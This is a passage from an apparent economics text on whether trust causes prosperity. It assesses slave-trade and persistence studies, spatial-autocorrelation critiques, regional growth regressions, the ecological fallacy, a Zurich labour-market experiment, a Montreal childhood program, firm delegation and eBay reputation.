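Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, measured trust itself. Their hypothesis is based on how people were enslaved. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle interviewed 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone. Kidnappers had taken just over 40 percent of them, armies had captured a little under a quarter, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20 percent. Where an acquaintance might sell you into slavery, it was sensible to trust nobody, and parents may have kept teaching this rule after the danger had passed.

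To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon combined records of slave shipments with the 2005 Afrobarometer, a survey of about 21,700 people in 17 countries. They estimated how many people slave traders had taken from each of 185 ethnic groups, relative to the size of the group's land. Respondents rated their trust in their relatives, neighbors, local council, own ethnic group and other ethnic groups from 0 to 3.

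People from heavily raided groups were less trusting on all five measures. One standard deviation more exposure to the slave trade was associated with about 0.15 points less trust in neighbors and 0.09 points less trust in other ethnic groups. The effect was smallest for trust in other groups, which is the closest of the five measures to generalized trust. The slave trade accounts for only about 1 percent of the differences in how much individuals trust their neighbors.

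Groups that were already distrustful might have sold more of their own people, which would produce the same pattern. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used the distance from each group's homeland to the coast as an instrument, since traders bought slaves at the coast. The estimated effects were somewhat larger with the instrument, but the differences could have been due to chance.

The exclusion restriction is that distance from the coast affects trust only through the slave trade. Nunn and Wantchekon argue that most of the region had no overseas trade before the slave ships came, so living near the sea brought few other advantages. They controlled for malaria, missions, colonial railways, fishing and distance from the old trade routes across the Sahara. They also looked at places without this slave trade and found no significant relationship between distance from the coast and trust, either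 in ten Asian countries or in a sample from Chile, Britain and Scandinavia.

They calculated that a direct effect of distance would have to be eight times the relationship they found in Asia before they could no longer be confident that the slave trade had lowered trust in local councils. The Asian data cannot rule out an effect that large, because the Asian relationship is close to zero and its margin of error is about three times the threshold. However, most of their other estimates from outside Africa point in the opposite direction, and a direct effect in that direction would mean that they had understated how much the slave trade had lowered trust.

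*Narrow and scientific replication* (2013) reproduced the original estimates exactly, then confirmed the results with the 2008 round of the Afrobarometer, which added two countries and more ethnic groups. The finding is therefore unlikely to be an accident of who answered the survey in 2005. But the replication used the same design, so it would reproduce any flaw in the instrument or in the treatment of neighboring groups that resemble each other.

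Low trust can be a habit or an accurate judgment of untrustworthy people and institutions. Nunn and Wantchekon separated the two by studying people who had moved away from their group's homeland, since people who move keep their beliefs but change their surroundings. The history of a person's ancestors mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where the person now lived. Surroundings still mattered, because the effect on trust in the local council fell by almost half when they controlled for how well and how honestly respondents thought the council worked.

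### From the origins of trust to its effects

An earlier study by Nunn (2008) found that the slave trade also made African countries poorer. Dividing this loss of income by the loss of trust would not reliably estimate the effect of trust on income. It would use the slave trade as an instrument, and the exclusion restriction would clearly fail. Nunn and Wantchekon describe how the slave trade damaged legal and political institutions, which could keep a country poor whether or not its people trusted each other. In the formula, *d* and *p* would both be negative, so *d*/*p* would be positive and the estimate would exaggerate the benefit of trust.

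The same problem would arise in Italy if someone used medieval self-government to estimate the effect of civic capital on income. Free cities also had courts that could overrule officials, and those courts may have helped merchants directly.

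## How do regional correlations mislead?

Italy is the standard example of how a lack of trust might make a region poorer. In a 1990 survey, only 5.5 percent of people in Sardinia said that most people can be trusted, the lowest share among the 54 European regions compared in *Social Capital and Regional Economic Growth* (Beugelsdijk and van Schaik, 2003). Northern Italy was in the most trusting group, with shares above 44 percent. The north is also far richer, with output per person in Lombardy more than twice that in Calabria. Italy's 20 regions roughly follow this pattern, so the evidence that trust and prosperity go together looks strong.

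However, most of those 20 regions repeat the same comparison between north and south. Lombardy resembles its northern neighbors in trust, income, climate and industry, and Calabria resembles its southern ones. Anything that differs between north and south will therefore correlate with income across the 20 regions. Average temperature would also predict income, but that wouldn't show that colder weather would make Calabria richer.

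A formula shows how much evidence the regions really contain. Suppose that *n* regions fall into equal blocks of *m* regions each, and that the correlation between two regions in the same block is *ρ*. For estimating an average, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent regions. With 20 regions in two blocks of ten and a correlation of 0.9, that is 20/9.1, or about 2.2. Even with a correlation of 0.5 it is only 3.6.

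A researcher who treats the regions as 20 separate pieces of evidence can greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. If trust and income have a correlation of 0.9 across 20 regions, the usual formula gives a *t* of almost 9, far above the standard threshold of 2. But if the regions amount to only two independent observations, a close fit is uninformative, because two points always lie exactly on a straight line, whatever the variables are.

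### Unrelated maps that match

Regional correlations can mislead because of spatial trends and spatial autocorrelation. A spatial trend is a change across the whole map, such as the rise in income from southern to northern Italy. Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other, which leaves fewer independent observations than there are regions. Statisticians have known about these problems since at least 1914, when William Gosset, writing as "Student", published a paper on false correlations due to position in time or space.

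Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, measured how often unrelated geographic variables appear to be related. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two numbers, a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two sets of numbers separately, so neither could have caused the other, but in each set nearby towns had similar values. Within each set, the correlation between the values of towns a tenth of the square's width apart was about 0.44, which Conley and Kelly consider realistic.

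They then regressed the modern outcome on the historical variable for many pairs of maps, without correcting for the resemblance between neighbors. The *t*-statistic exceeded 2 in size in 38 percent of the regressions, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected if the towns had been independent. It exceeded 3 in 21 percent and 4 in 8 percent. A result would have needed a *t* of 4.4 to be as convincing as a *t* of 2 normally is. For estimating an average, the 250 towns gave only as much information as about 12 independent ones. A spatial trend, which these maps lacked, would have made the problem worse.

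Persistence studies, such as Nunn and Wantchekon's work on the slave trade, link a present outcome of a place to an event or condition there long ago. Large *t*-statistics are common in these studies, and spatial autocorrelation can produce them. Critics often suspect that the researchers tried many versions of a regression and published the best, but that could hardly produce a *t* of 5, though it might raise one from 1.5 to 2.

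*The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) made an early version of this critique, examining 28 studies from leading economics journals. Some historical variables seemed to have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being flukes, yet more than a third of the time, artificial noise explained the modern outcome better. A follow-up, *Understanding Persistence*, added three simple checks for spatial trends to 25 studies and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

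### A placebo test for maps

In medicine, a placebo test compares a drug with a pill that cannot work. Shuffling the historical variable among places, for example by giving Sweden's value to Argentina, would be a poor equivalent for a persistence study because it would destroy the resemblance between neighbors that makes the correlations misleading.

Conley and Kelly therefore generate artificial histories that keep it. They first remove the spatial trend from the real historical variable. Next they estimate how quickly the resemblance between places fades with distance, using the formula

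correlation = exp(−*h*/*θ*),

where *h* is the distance between two places and *θ* sets how far the resemblance extends. At a distance of 2*θ*, the correlation is down to about 0.14. A computer then draws many artificial variables with the same pattern, plus some noise specific to each place, and reruns the study's regression with each of them.

The test measures how often an artificial history does as well as the real one. It also measures how often an artificial history is statistically significant by the study's own method, which should happen about 5 percent of the time. Conley and Kelly ran the test on 24 studies, and this second rate was below 10 percent for only three of them.

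Their correction first adds to the regression a smooth surface fitted to the map, like a mesh of a few curves running north to south and a few running east to west. This removes trends of almost any shape. To deal with the remaining resemblance between neighbors, they then divide the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and base the margin of error on differences between blocks. This is much more demanding, because with four blocks a result needs a *t* of about 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

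They applied the correction to one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies. Almost all had originally been significant at the 5 percent level, most by a wide margin. After the correction, two were significant at the 5 percent level and four at the 10 percent level. If history had no effect in any of the 30 cases, chance alone would produce one or two significant results at the 5 percent level and about three at the 10 percent level.

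### How the trust studies fare

Two of the 30 regressions have trust as their outcome. Nunn and Wantchekon related trust in neighbors to the slave trade, and Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Meng Xue found that people are more trusting today in societies whose traditional tales punish tricksters. Two other regressions relate income to events mentioned in debates about trust: the slave trade, in an earlier study by Nunn, and the Spanish Inquisition, in a study by Mauricio Drelichman and colleagues.

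The table gives Conley and Kelly's *p*-values, each the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the historical variable had no effect. The simple trend is a basic control for geography. The full correction uses the flexible surface and the large blocks.

| Outcome and historical variable | Original *p* | With simple trend | With full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in neighbors, slave trade | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
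| Trust, punished tricksters | 0.004 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Income, slave trade | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Income, Inquisition | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

The folklore result holds up, but less clearly on a further test. Conley and Kelly replaced the trust data with artificial data made of a spatial trend and noise, and about one in ten of these artificial outcomes gave a result as strong as the real one.

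Nunn and Wantchekon's result passed the placebo test, both in its original form and with the simple trend. It failed only after Conley and Kelly added the flexible surface and separate controls for three areas around the main cities of western Nigeria. It was then insignificant even by ordinary standards, without the large blocks, so overstated precision alone does not explain why it disappeared. If much of the contrast between heavily raided and less affected groups lies in those areas, the controls could remove a real effect along with a false one.

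The flexible surface in general carries the same risk. In a study of literacy in nineteenth-century Germany, the surface alone explains about 80 percent of the variation. If an old institution really did raise literacy, and was common in one corner of the country and rare in the opposite one, the surface would absorb most of its effect, and the regression would have little variation left from which to detect it.

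Persistence researchers could make this reply. They could also point out that Conley and Kelly tested only one regression from each study, whereas the original researchers usually support their case with others, such as Nunn and Wantchekon's comparison of people who had moved away from their group's homeland. A different measure of the resemblance between places might also give different results. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that draws on other outcomes recorded in the same places.

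Conley and Kelly write that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They don't claim to have disproved any of the studies. An insignificant result after their correction means that the margin of error includes zero, but it may also include a large effect.

Neither of the two trust regressions estimates the effect of trust on income. Tabellini's study of culture and income is not among the 30, but it also compares neighboring regions. Past literacy in Italy follows a north-south pattern, and patterns like this make ordinary margins of error too small.

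### Does trust predict growth across regions?

Several researchers have tested the link between trust and growth directly with regional data. Beugelsdijk and van Schaik (2005) asked whether Putnam's ideas about Italy hold for Western Europe. They studied growth between 1950 and 1998 in 54 regions of seven countries, and controlled for initial income, schooling, investment, large cities and the income of adjoining regions.

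Trust had no detectable relationship with growth. Its estimated coefficient was 0.011, with a standard error of 0.086, and it stayed insignificant in every combination of control variables tested. Unpaid work for clubs and associations did have a clear positive relationship with growth.

This is weaker evidence against an effect of trust on growth than it seems. Comparable regional prices were not available, so Beugelsdijk and van Schaik measured each region's income relative to its country's average. That removed differences between countries from the growth data but not from the trust data. Much of the variation in trust, such as the gap between Dutch and French regions, therefore could not match any difference in measured growth, which pulls the estimate toward zero. They also measured trust in 1990, after most of the growth had happened.

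The same two researchers found a more positive result in *Differences in social capital between 54 Western European regions* (2005), where they combined several measures into one index. Regions with higher scores tended to be more developed, though the researchers describe this result as preliminary.

Peiró Palomino, Forte Deltell and Tortosa-Ausina (*Does Social Capital Matter for European Regional Growth?*, 2013) used newer data, from 1995 to 2008, on 85 regions, including some in formerly communist countries. They added country fixed effects, so they compared regions only with others in the same country, and controlled for growth in neighboring regions. Given their data and model, they found an 80 percent probability that trust has a positive effect on growth, where 50 percent would mean that the data favored neither a positive nor a negative effect.

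Their central estimate is that ten more points of trust go with about 0.11 percentage points of extra growth a year. The 95 percent range, about −0.13 to 0.36, includes zero but not Deloitte's half a point. The published version, *Does social capital matter for European regional growth?* (Forte, Peiró-Palomino and Tortosa-Ausina, 2015), concludes only that trust "might have some implications" for regional growth.

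Nowrasteh and Forrester used fixed effects to compare each of nine groups of US states with its own past between 1972 and 2016. They found no significant relationship between trust and later growth in personal income. In their main version with yearly data, a rise in trust from 40 to 50 percent changes annual growth by between −0.26 and 0.24 points. Letting each group follow its own long-term trend widens the range to between −0.41 and 0.85, which does include Deloitte's figure.

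Their trust data are also very noisy. In the seven-state group from Missouri to North Dakota, the measured share of trusting people ranged from 28 to 67 percent, and in many groups it often moved by ten points from one year to the next. Nowrasteh and Forrester acknowledge that this noise pushes their estimates toward zero, so their null result is weak evidence on whether trust matters.

### Why the regional results differ

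Other regional studies add to the disagreement. Peiró Palomino and colleagues report that a study by Friedrich Schneider and colleagues found slower growth in more trusting European regions between 1980 and 1996. In the United States, Oguzhan Dincer and Eric Uslaner found that more trusting states grew faster in the 1990s. Nowrasteh and Forrester object that Dincer and Uslaner did not adjust growth for population, so a state could appear to do well just because people moved there. *Social capital and economic growth in the regions of Europe* studied 190 regions between 2002 and 2016 and linked faster growth to bridging social capital, meaning ties between people from different groups.

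The inclusion of very trusting Nordic regions and distrustful eastern ones is unlikely to be the main reason that Peiró Palomino and colleagues' result differs from the earlier European ones, though they suggest it is part of the reason. Their country fixed effects remove differences between countries, so a country that counts as a single region contributes nothing to the estimate. Eight of their 21 countries count as single regions, including Denmark, Finland, the Czech Republic and the three Baltic states. Leaving out eastern Germany, only 13 of the 85 regions are eastern ones that can be compared with others in the same country.

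The period studied probably matters more. Between 1950 and 1998, poorer regions of Western Europe tended to catch up with richer ones. If trusting regions started out richer, they had less room for catch-up growth, and a regression can only partly correct for this. The years from 1995 to 2008 included a long boom and the entry of eastern countries into the European Union.

The methods differed too. Nowrasteh and Forrester followed each group of states over time, while the European studies compared regions with each other. These two comparisons can give opposite results for regions, as they can for countries.

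In most European countries, trust varies little from region to region. Nowrasteh and Forrester point out that comparisons within countries therefore rely mainly on evidence from Belgium, Italy and Spain, where trust varies more. As a result, a study of dozens of European regions can depend heavily on the contrast between northern and southern Italy that it was meant to test.

### What is true of regions may not be true of people

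Even a perfectly measured regional correlation can mislead people about individuals. The table describes three imaginary regions with 100 inhabitants each.

| Region | People who trust | Average income of those who trust | Average income of those who do not | Average income of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B | 40 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| C | 60 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

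Across the regions, trust and income are perfectly correlated, and each extra trusting person per hundred goes with $500 more income per head. But within each region, people who trust others earn exactly as much as people who don't. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern among groups must also hold among their members.

Pooling all 300 people does not solve the problem. The 120 who trust others earn $33,333 on average, and the 180 who don't earn $27,778. A national survey would therefore show that trusting people earn about $5,600 more, but only because more of them live in C.

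Two explanations fit this table. In the first, C is rich because it has a good port, and its wealth makes people more trusting. Trust then contributes nothing to income. In the second, C is rich because so many of its people trust each other. Firms there write shorter contracts and hire fewer guards, which raises wages for everyone, including people who don't trust others. Trust is then very valuable, but it benefits the whole region, so comparing neighbors would not show its effect.

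Neither the correlation between regions nor the lack of one within them shows whether trust raises income. To find out, researchers would need to see what happens to income in A when trust rises there for some reason unrelated to the port.

In real data, unlike in the table, the relationship may differ from one part of the map to another. Conley and Kelly split the maps of 27 persistence studies into large blocks and estimated a simplified version of each regression within every block. In 18 of the studies, the effect in at least one block had the opposite sign to the overall effect. In one study this was true of every block, so the overall result came entirely from differences between blocks.

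### People who move

Regions also differ because people choose where to live. Suppose North and South each have 100 inhabitants, 40 of whom trust strangers. Wages are higher in North, and ten people move there from South. All ten are trusting, perhaps because starting again in an unfamiliar city takes some confidence in strangers.

South now has 30 trusting people out of 90, or 33 percent, while North has 50 out of 110, or 45 percent. The regions differ by 12 points although nobody has become more or less trusting. Higher wages caused the gap in trust, but a researcher who compared the two regions afterward might conclude that trust had caused the higher wages.

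Moving can also change average incomes. If the ten people who left were among the best educated, South's average income falls and North's may rise. A regional correlation would then partly reflect who lives where, even if no individual had gained anything from trusting others.

This kind of sorting matters only if people take their attitudes with them and move in large enough numbers. Nunn and Wantchekon's results for people who had left their homelands suggest that migrants keep much of their trust or mistrust. But Beugelsdijk and van Schaik cite research showing that migration plays only a minor role in differences between European regions, so sorting probably doesn't explain most of the gap between northern and southern Italy. Still, small flows in the same direction can add up over several generations, and the people who leave may differ sharply from those who stay.

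Region fixed effects would not remove this problem, because migration changes a region's population over time. Following individuals as they move would help, or recording both where people grew up and where they live now.

### Predicting a poor region's gain

Regional correlations may mislead advocates of policies to raise trust into using a rich region as a forecast for a poor one. In the three-region table, trust is 40 points higher in C than in A, and each point goes with an extra $500 per person. They would then forecast that A would gain $20,000 per person and become as rich as C if its people trusted each other as much as people in C do.

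To see the error, let income in each region be

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *cW*,

where *T* is trust, *b* is the income that one more point of trust really brings, and *W* stands for everything else that makes a region rich, such as ports, schools and courts. Suppose that *W* rises by *d* for each additional point of trust as one goes from poor regions to rich ones. The slope across regions is then

*b* + *cd*.

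The forecast uses the whole slope, but a policy that raises only trust adds only *b* per point. If ports, schools and courts account for $450 of the $500, raising trust in A by 40 points would add $2,000 per person instead of $20,000. An AI intermediary that made people in A as willing to deal with strangers as people in C would still leave A without a port.

Raising trust in Sardinia from 5.5 to 45 percent, about the level of northern Italy, would be a far larger rise than any country in Roth's data has achieved. A rough calculation using the central estimate of Peiró Palomino and colleagues suggests it would add about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. After 25 years, income would be about 11 percent higher than otherwise, whereas Lombardy is more than 100 percent richer than Calabria. The margin of error runs from about 12 percent lower to about 40 percent higher.

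## Does trust pay for people and firms when other things are held fixed?

Regions differ in their ports, schools and courts as well as in trust, and researchers can seldom change one without the others. In a laboratory, they can change trust alone. For *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) changed what some participants believed about the people they were about to trade with, then measured how much the trade was worth. An earlier version circulated in 2018 as *The Causal Effect of Trust*.

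### Changing beliefs in a laboratory market

The experiment took place in Zurich with 629 people, mostly students. Each market had seven employers and ten workers, although the instructions called them buyers and sellers, and nearly all the markets ran for 15 rounds. In each round an employer could hire one worker by offering a wage and asking for a level of effort between 1 and 9. The worker then chose how hard to work, whatever the contract said. At effort *e*, the employer received 100 points with probability *e*/10 and 10 points otherwise, which gives an expected profit of

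10 + 9*e* − *w*,

where *w* is the wage. Effort cost the worker nothing at level 1 and 15 points at level 9. Each extra unit was worth 9 points to the employer and never cost the worker more than 3, so hard work made the pair richer, but a selfish worker would still choose level 1.

Before the first round, the researchers showed employers a graph from a real earlier session. Some saw the market in which workers had responded most strongly to higher wages, and others saw the market in which workers had responded least. When asked to predict effort at different wages, employers who had seen the encouraging graph expected significantly more effort at every wage. Their predictions roughly matched those of the workers, who had seen no graph, while the other employers' predictions were lower. The experiment therefore compares something like ordinary trust with unusual distrust, and provides little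 evidence about the effect of raising trust above its ordinary level.

The researchers also varied the rules. Under weak rules, employers could pay less than they had promised, and everyone's identification number changed each round, so nobody could recognize an earlier partner. Medium rules made the promised wage binding. Strong rules also let everyone keep the same number, so employers could rehire good workers and avoid bad ones. The table shows average wages paid and average effort.

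| Rules | Wage, trusting employers | Wage, distrustful employers | Effort, trusting employers | Effort, distrustful employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 33.9 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong | 43.3 | 17.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

Under weak rules, trust had no detectable effect on the gains from trade. Employers promised generous wages but kept their promises in only about one deal in eight. Workers soon noticed, and even those who would have worked hard in return for a good wage had little reason to, because they rarely received one.

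Under medium rules, trust raised effort for a while. Trusting employers paid about twice as much, and some workers responded, but others took the money and did as little as possible. On average, employers paid an extra 17.4 points in wages and got 1.4 more units of effort, worth only 12.6 points. They gradually noticed this and cut wages, and by the last round the difference in effort was no longer statistically significant.

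The gain lasted under strong rules. Trusting employers offered new workers about 41 points and paid about 50 when they sought out the same worker again. A bad result made them 28 percentage points more likely to drop a worker. Distrustful employers offered new workers only 13 points. Almost everyone slacks at that wage, which seemed to confirm these employers' distrust, and they never found out who would have repaid a higher wage with more effort. In the trusting markets, effort fell only toward the end, when few future deals were left to protect. In two markets that ran longer, for 25 rounds, it fell correspondingly later.

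In a further set of markets, distrustful employers could see the results of every worker in the market, not just those they had hired. These shared records made up for the lack of trust, and effort rose to about the level of the trusting markets, although these employers had started out with the same discouraging graph. This may be the experiment's most relevant result for AI intermediaries, since they could plausibly pass on reliable records.

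Bartling and colleagues conclude that trust and enforcement can be complements, each making the other more valuable, until enforcement is good enough to replace trust. They warn that a regression that controls for both but ignores their interaction can mislead. In their experiment, trust raised effort by an average of about 1.2 units across the three sets of rules, which is far too high for weak rules and far too low for strong ones. Cross-country regressions usually report an average of this kind. Bjørnskov finds the opposite pattern, with trust mattering less where regulation is more favorable to business, but this could still be consistent with the experiment if the countries with the best institutions have already reached the stage where enforcement replaces trust.

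The employers did not profit from their trust. Under strong rules, the averages in the table imply an expected profit of about 16 points a deal for trusting employers and 22 for distrustful ones. Leaving out the last five rounds, when effort collapsed, narrows this to about 20 against 23. Over all rounds, workers kept about 36 points a deal after the cost of their effort in the trusting markets, compared with 15 in the distrustful markets. Workers thus gained about 21 points a deal and employers lost about 6, leaving the two sides together about 15 points better off. Within a trusting market, employers who paid more earned more than those who paid less, so they had no obvious reason to pay less.

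There were only five markets for each combination of rules and beliefs, and the effects under medium and strong rules differ clearly only when the final rounds are left out. Still, this is the cleanest evidence that trust by itself can cause economic gains, because which employers were trusting was random.

### Training disruptive boys in Montreal

In *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills*, Algan, Beasley and colleagues (2022) studied a program that raised trust among young boys, and they followed the boys until age 39.

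In 1984, kindergarten teachers in poor areas of Montreal rated the behavior of the boys in their classes. Researchers selected the 250 most disruptive from a sample of 1,037 and drew names from a box to decide who would be offered training. The draw put 69 boys in the training group and 181 in the control group.

The training took place at school in weekly 45-minute sessions over two years, when the boys were seven to nine. Each small group had one or two of the disruptive boys, and the rest were boys teachers had picked for being considerate. Nine sessions covered social skills, such as how to invite another child to play, and ten covered self-control, such as what to do when teased. The boys practiced working out what someone else had intended before reacting.

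Algan and colleagues measured trust with an index of several questions, including whether a boy trusted strangers, teachers and the police, and whether he assumed that a child who bumped into him had done it on purpose. At ages 10 to 13, boys in the training group scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than the control group, which closed about half of the gap with the less disruptive boys in the sample. At ages 14 to 17, they scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, which closed about two-thirds of the gap.

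The researchers then matched 98 percent of the 250 to Canadian tax records. Between the ages of 20 and 39, men from the training group earned on average C$5,708 a year more from work than men from the control group, or about 20 percent more. They also received less in social transfers, C$1,507 a year compared with C$2,436 for the control group. Counting lower crime and other savings, Algan and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on the program had returned about $11 by the time the men were 39.

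Because the offer was made at random, the program very probably caused much of this difference, although the size of the effect is uncertain with 69 boys. But the program changed more than trust. Boys in the training group also controlled their aggression better, by about as much as they had gained in trust, and for some years they paid attention better. By their late teens, 62 percent of them had repeated a grade, compared with 77 percent of the control group. Employers will value men who finished school and control their temper, whether or not those men trust strangers. The trust index also measures more than trust, because it includes teachers' reports of whether a boy was inconsiderate.

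Using the draw as an instrument for trust gives an estimate that is not credible. Dividing the C$5,708 gain in yearly earnings by the average gain in trust of 0.17 standard deviations implies that raising trust by one standard deviation adds about C$33,600 a year. The control group earned about C$28,500 a year, so this moderately large rise in trust would more than double a man's earnings. The exclusion restriction fails because the training could also raise earnings through self-control and schooling. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give some boys the self-control sessions alone and compare them with boys who had the whole course.

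### Trust and delegation inside firms

The factory owners Bhave interviewed could run only as many plants as they had relatives to manage them. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2012), in *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, looked for the same constraint in 12 countries. In the summer of 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers and asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The interviewers did not tell managers that they were scoring the answers, and knew nothing about the firms' finances.

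Bloom and colleagues compared these scores with the share of people around each firm's headquarters who say that most people can be trusted. Firms delegated 0.15 standard deviations more in regions with 12 more trusting people in every hundred (one standard deviation). With controls for country, industry, local income, firm size and workers' education, the figure was 0.07. The relationship was about three times as strong when the chief executive and plant manager worked at different sites, and was not statistically significant when they shared a site. This would fit with trust mattering mainly where a boss cannot watch. It also suggests that an owner who can monitor better, such as with Bhave's AI supervisor, would need less trust.

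Bloom and colleagues compared foreign-owned plants in the same region and found that those with owners from more trusting countries had more autonomy. This comparison is better than one between regions, because local conditions could explain a link between a region's trust and its firms. A Swedish-owned plant and a French-owned plant in California, for example, operate under the same laws and hire from the same workforce.

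For 422 of these plants, the researchers also used surveys that ask people in one country how much they trust people from another. The French, for example, trust Belgians more than they trust the British, and a French-owned plant in Belgium typically has more autonomy than one in Britain. The researchers controlled for the owner's country and the plant's country, which removes the effects of any general French management style and of anything about Britain that affects all foreign owners equally. Plants still had more autonomy when people in the owner's country trusted people in the plant's country more.

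The controls cannot remove factors specific to a pair of countries. For example, managers in Paris may find it easier to talk to managers in Brussels, or may have done so for longer. The result held when Bloom and colleagues controlled for distance, a shared language, colonial ties and similar legal systems. When they used religious similarity between countries as an instrument for trust, the estimate nearly doubled. But a shared religion may also bring shared habits of work and communication, which could encourage delegation directly, so the instrument adds less evidence than the comparison of pairs does.

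This is strong correlational evidence that trust affects how firms organize themselves, but weaker evidence that it makes countries more productive. Within a country, regions with trust 12 points higher had firms about 30 percent larger, and Bloom and colleagues argue that this helps productive firms take business from unproductive ones. They did not test whether it raised output per worker. Many things besides trust could make a region's firms large. The comparison of average firm size also relies on only 110 regions, and neighboring regions resemble each other, which makes such data unreliable.

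### The individual optimum of trust

Using European survey data, Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2016) found in *The Right Amount of Trust* that income rises with how strongly people trust others, up to a point, and then falls.

They explain this with two kinds of mistake. Wary people avoid cheats but turn down profitable deals. Very trusting people take the good deals along with some bad ones, and others cheat them more often. Both losses are easy to see in an example. Suppose that 80 percent of potential partners are honest, and that someone can invest 100 in any of five deals. An honest partner brings a profit of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, depending on the deal, and a dishonest one takes the whole 100. A deal with profit *g* is then worth

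0.8*g* − 0.2 × 100

on average, which is −12, −4, 4, 12 and 20 for the five deals. The investor should accept the best three. But an investor who believes that a share *q* of people are honest will accept any deal for which *qg* exceeds (1 − *q*) × 100. The table shows what happens at different beliefs.

| Believed share of honest people | Deals accepted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 0 |
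| 70% | 50 | 20 |
| 80% | 30, 40 and 50 | 36 |
| 95% | All five | 20 |

The investor who believes 70 percent of partners are honest misses two good deals worth 16 in total. The one who believes 95 percent are honest accepts two bad deals that lose 16 in total. Both end up with 20. Accurate beliefs give the best result, so the best amount of trust depends on how honest other people are. If 95 percent of partners were honest, the most trusting investor in the table would do best.

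Trusting too much is the easier mistake to correct, because people who get cheated learn from it. Someone who trusts too little sees nothing go wrong, like the Zurich employers who never paid enough to discover a good worker. This may be why Butler and colleagues found that the level of trust that maximizes income is usually above that of the average person. They estimate that most people's beliefs are accurate enough to cost them little, but that 10 percent of people are so far off that they lose more than 13 percent of their income.

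Butler and colleagues suggest that people misjudge how much to trust others because they judge them by themselves, as Glaeser and colleagues suspected of the Harvard students, so very honest people take too many risks. In *The Right Amount of Trust* (2009), an early version of the study, participants also played an experimental game, and their performance rose and then fell with trust in the same way. That makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of the survey.

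The survey evidence is still a correlation. Losing a job or a business might make someone deeply suspicious, so the least trusting people could have low incomes even if suspicion didn't reduce income. People who give extreme answers may also differ from others in schooling or temperament. The lower incomes of the most trusting people are harder to explain as an effect of income on trust, because higher income would have to reduce trust only among people who already trust a lot.

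The pattern resembles the arch that Roth found across countries, but it has a different cause, and neither pattern implies the other. A person can make the mistake of trusting the people around them more than they deserve, but trust can rise across a whole country without anyone making that mistake if people become more honest at the same time.

### Why individual gains do not add up

Unlike country data, these studies can separate people's beliefs from the rules they trade under, and can show that owners from trusting countries delegate more even when their plants are abroad. But it would be wrong to multiply the gain they find for one person or firm by a country's population.

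One reason is that people compete for the same jobs. If the Montreal program had trained every disruptive boy in Canada, their earnings might have risen by much less than 20 percent, because some of the 69 it did train probably got jobs that would have gone to other applicants. The trial did not measure those applicants' losses. Training many thousands of boys might also affect wages in Montreal, whereas 69 are too few to do so.

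Firms compete for workers in the same way. Suppose a trusting firm and a distrustful one each employ 500 people. Each worker produces 12 units at the trusting firm and 10 at the distrustful one. The trusting firm delegates more and expands by hiring 100 people from its rival. Its output rises by 1,200 units, or 20 percent, but the rival's falls by 1,000, so the region's total output rises by only 200 units, or less than 2 percent. Bloom and colleagues add that expanding firms raise wages, and workers who move to a trusting region raise house prices. They expect both effects to limit the growth of firms in trusting regions but not to reverse it.

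Some individual losses also cancel out in the total. As in Algan and Cahuc's joint venture, output can rise with trust even when trusting people lose by it, because cheats gain what their victims lose, while nobody earns the profit from a good deal that a wary investor turns down. This may last only until easy victims tempt more people to cheat.

Comparisons between individuals can also miss gains that go to other people. In Zurich, trusting employers earned less than distrustful ones, so a researcher who looked only at employers would have concluded that trust lowers income. All of the benefit went to the workers, who had not seen a graph. In a real economy, customers, suppliers and later employers might also share in such benefits.

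The Zurich experiment measured these gains and losses because the researchers assigned whole markets to trust or distrust and recorded what both sides earned. But they fixed the number of employers and workers, so no firm could grow at a rival's expense and nobody could move to a better market. To estimate the effect for a country, researchers would have to study changes in trust across whole towns or trading networks and include the results for competitors and neighbors.

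## What did earlier intermediaries between strangers achieve?

Companies and governments have already made changes on that scale. Online marketplaces let millions of strangers deal with each other, and researchers have measured who gained when a marketplace published ratings, promised refunds or reached new buyers. Each of these intermediaries did part of the work that Bhave and others want AI to do, though none used AI in the sense meant here.

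### What a good name earned on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay before they receive the goods. In the early 2000s, they decided whom to trust mainly by using a reputation system, a record of past dealings. After a sale, the buyer could rate the seller +1, 0 or −1. Every listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones.

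Sellers with high scores tended to get higher prices, but they may also have written better descriptions or sold better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a member of the team, sold old postcards on eBay and had a score above 2,000, with one negative rating. He prepared 200 matched pairs of lots and, in each pair, randomly assigned one lot to his usual name and the other to one of seven new names with no record. Buyers got the same service under every name.

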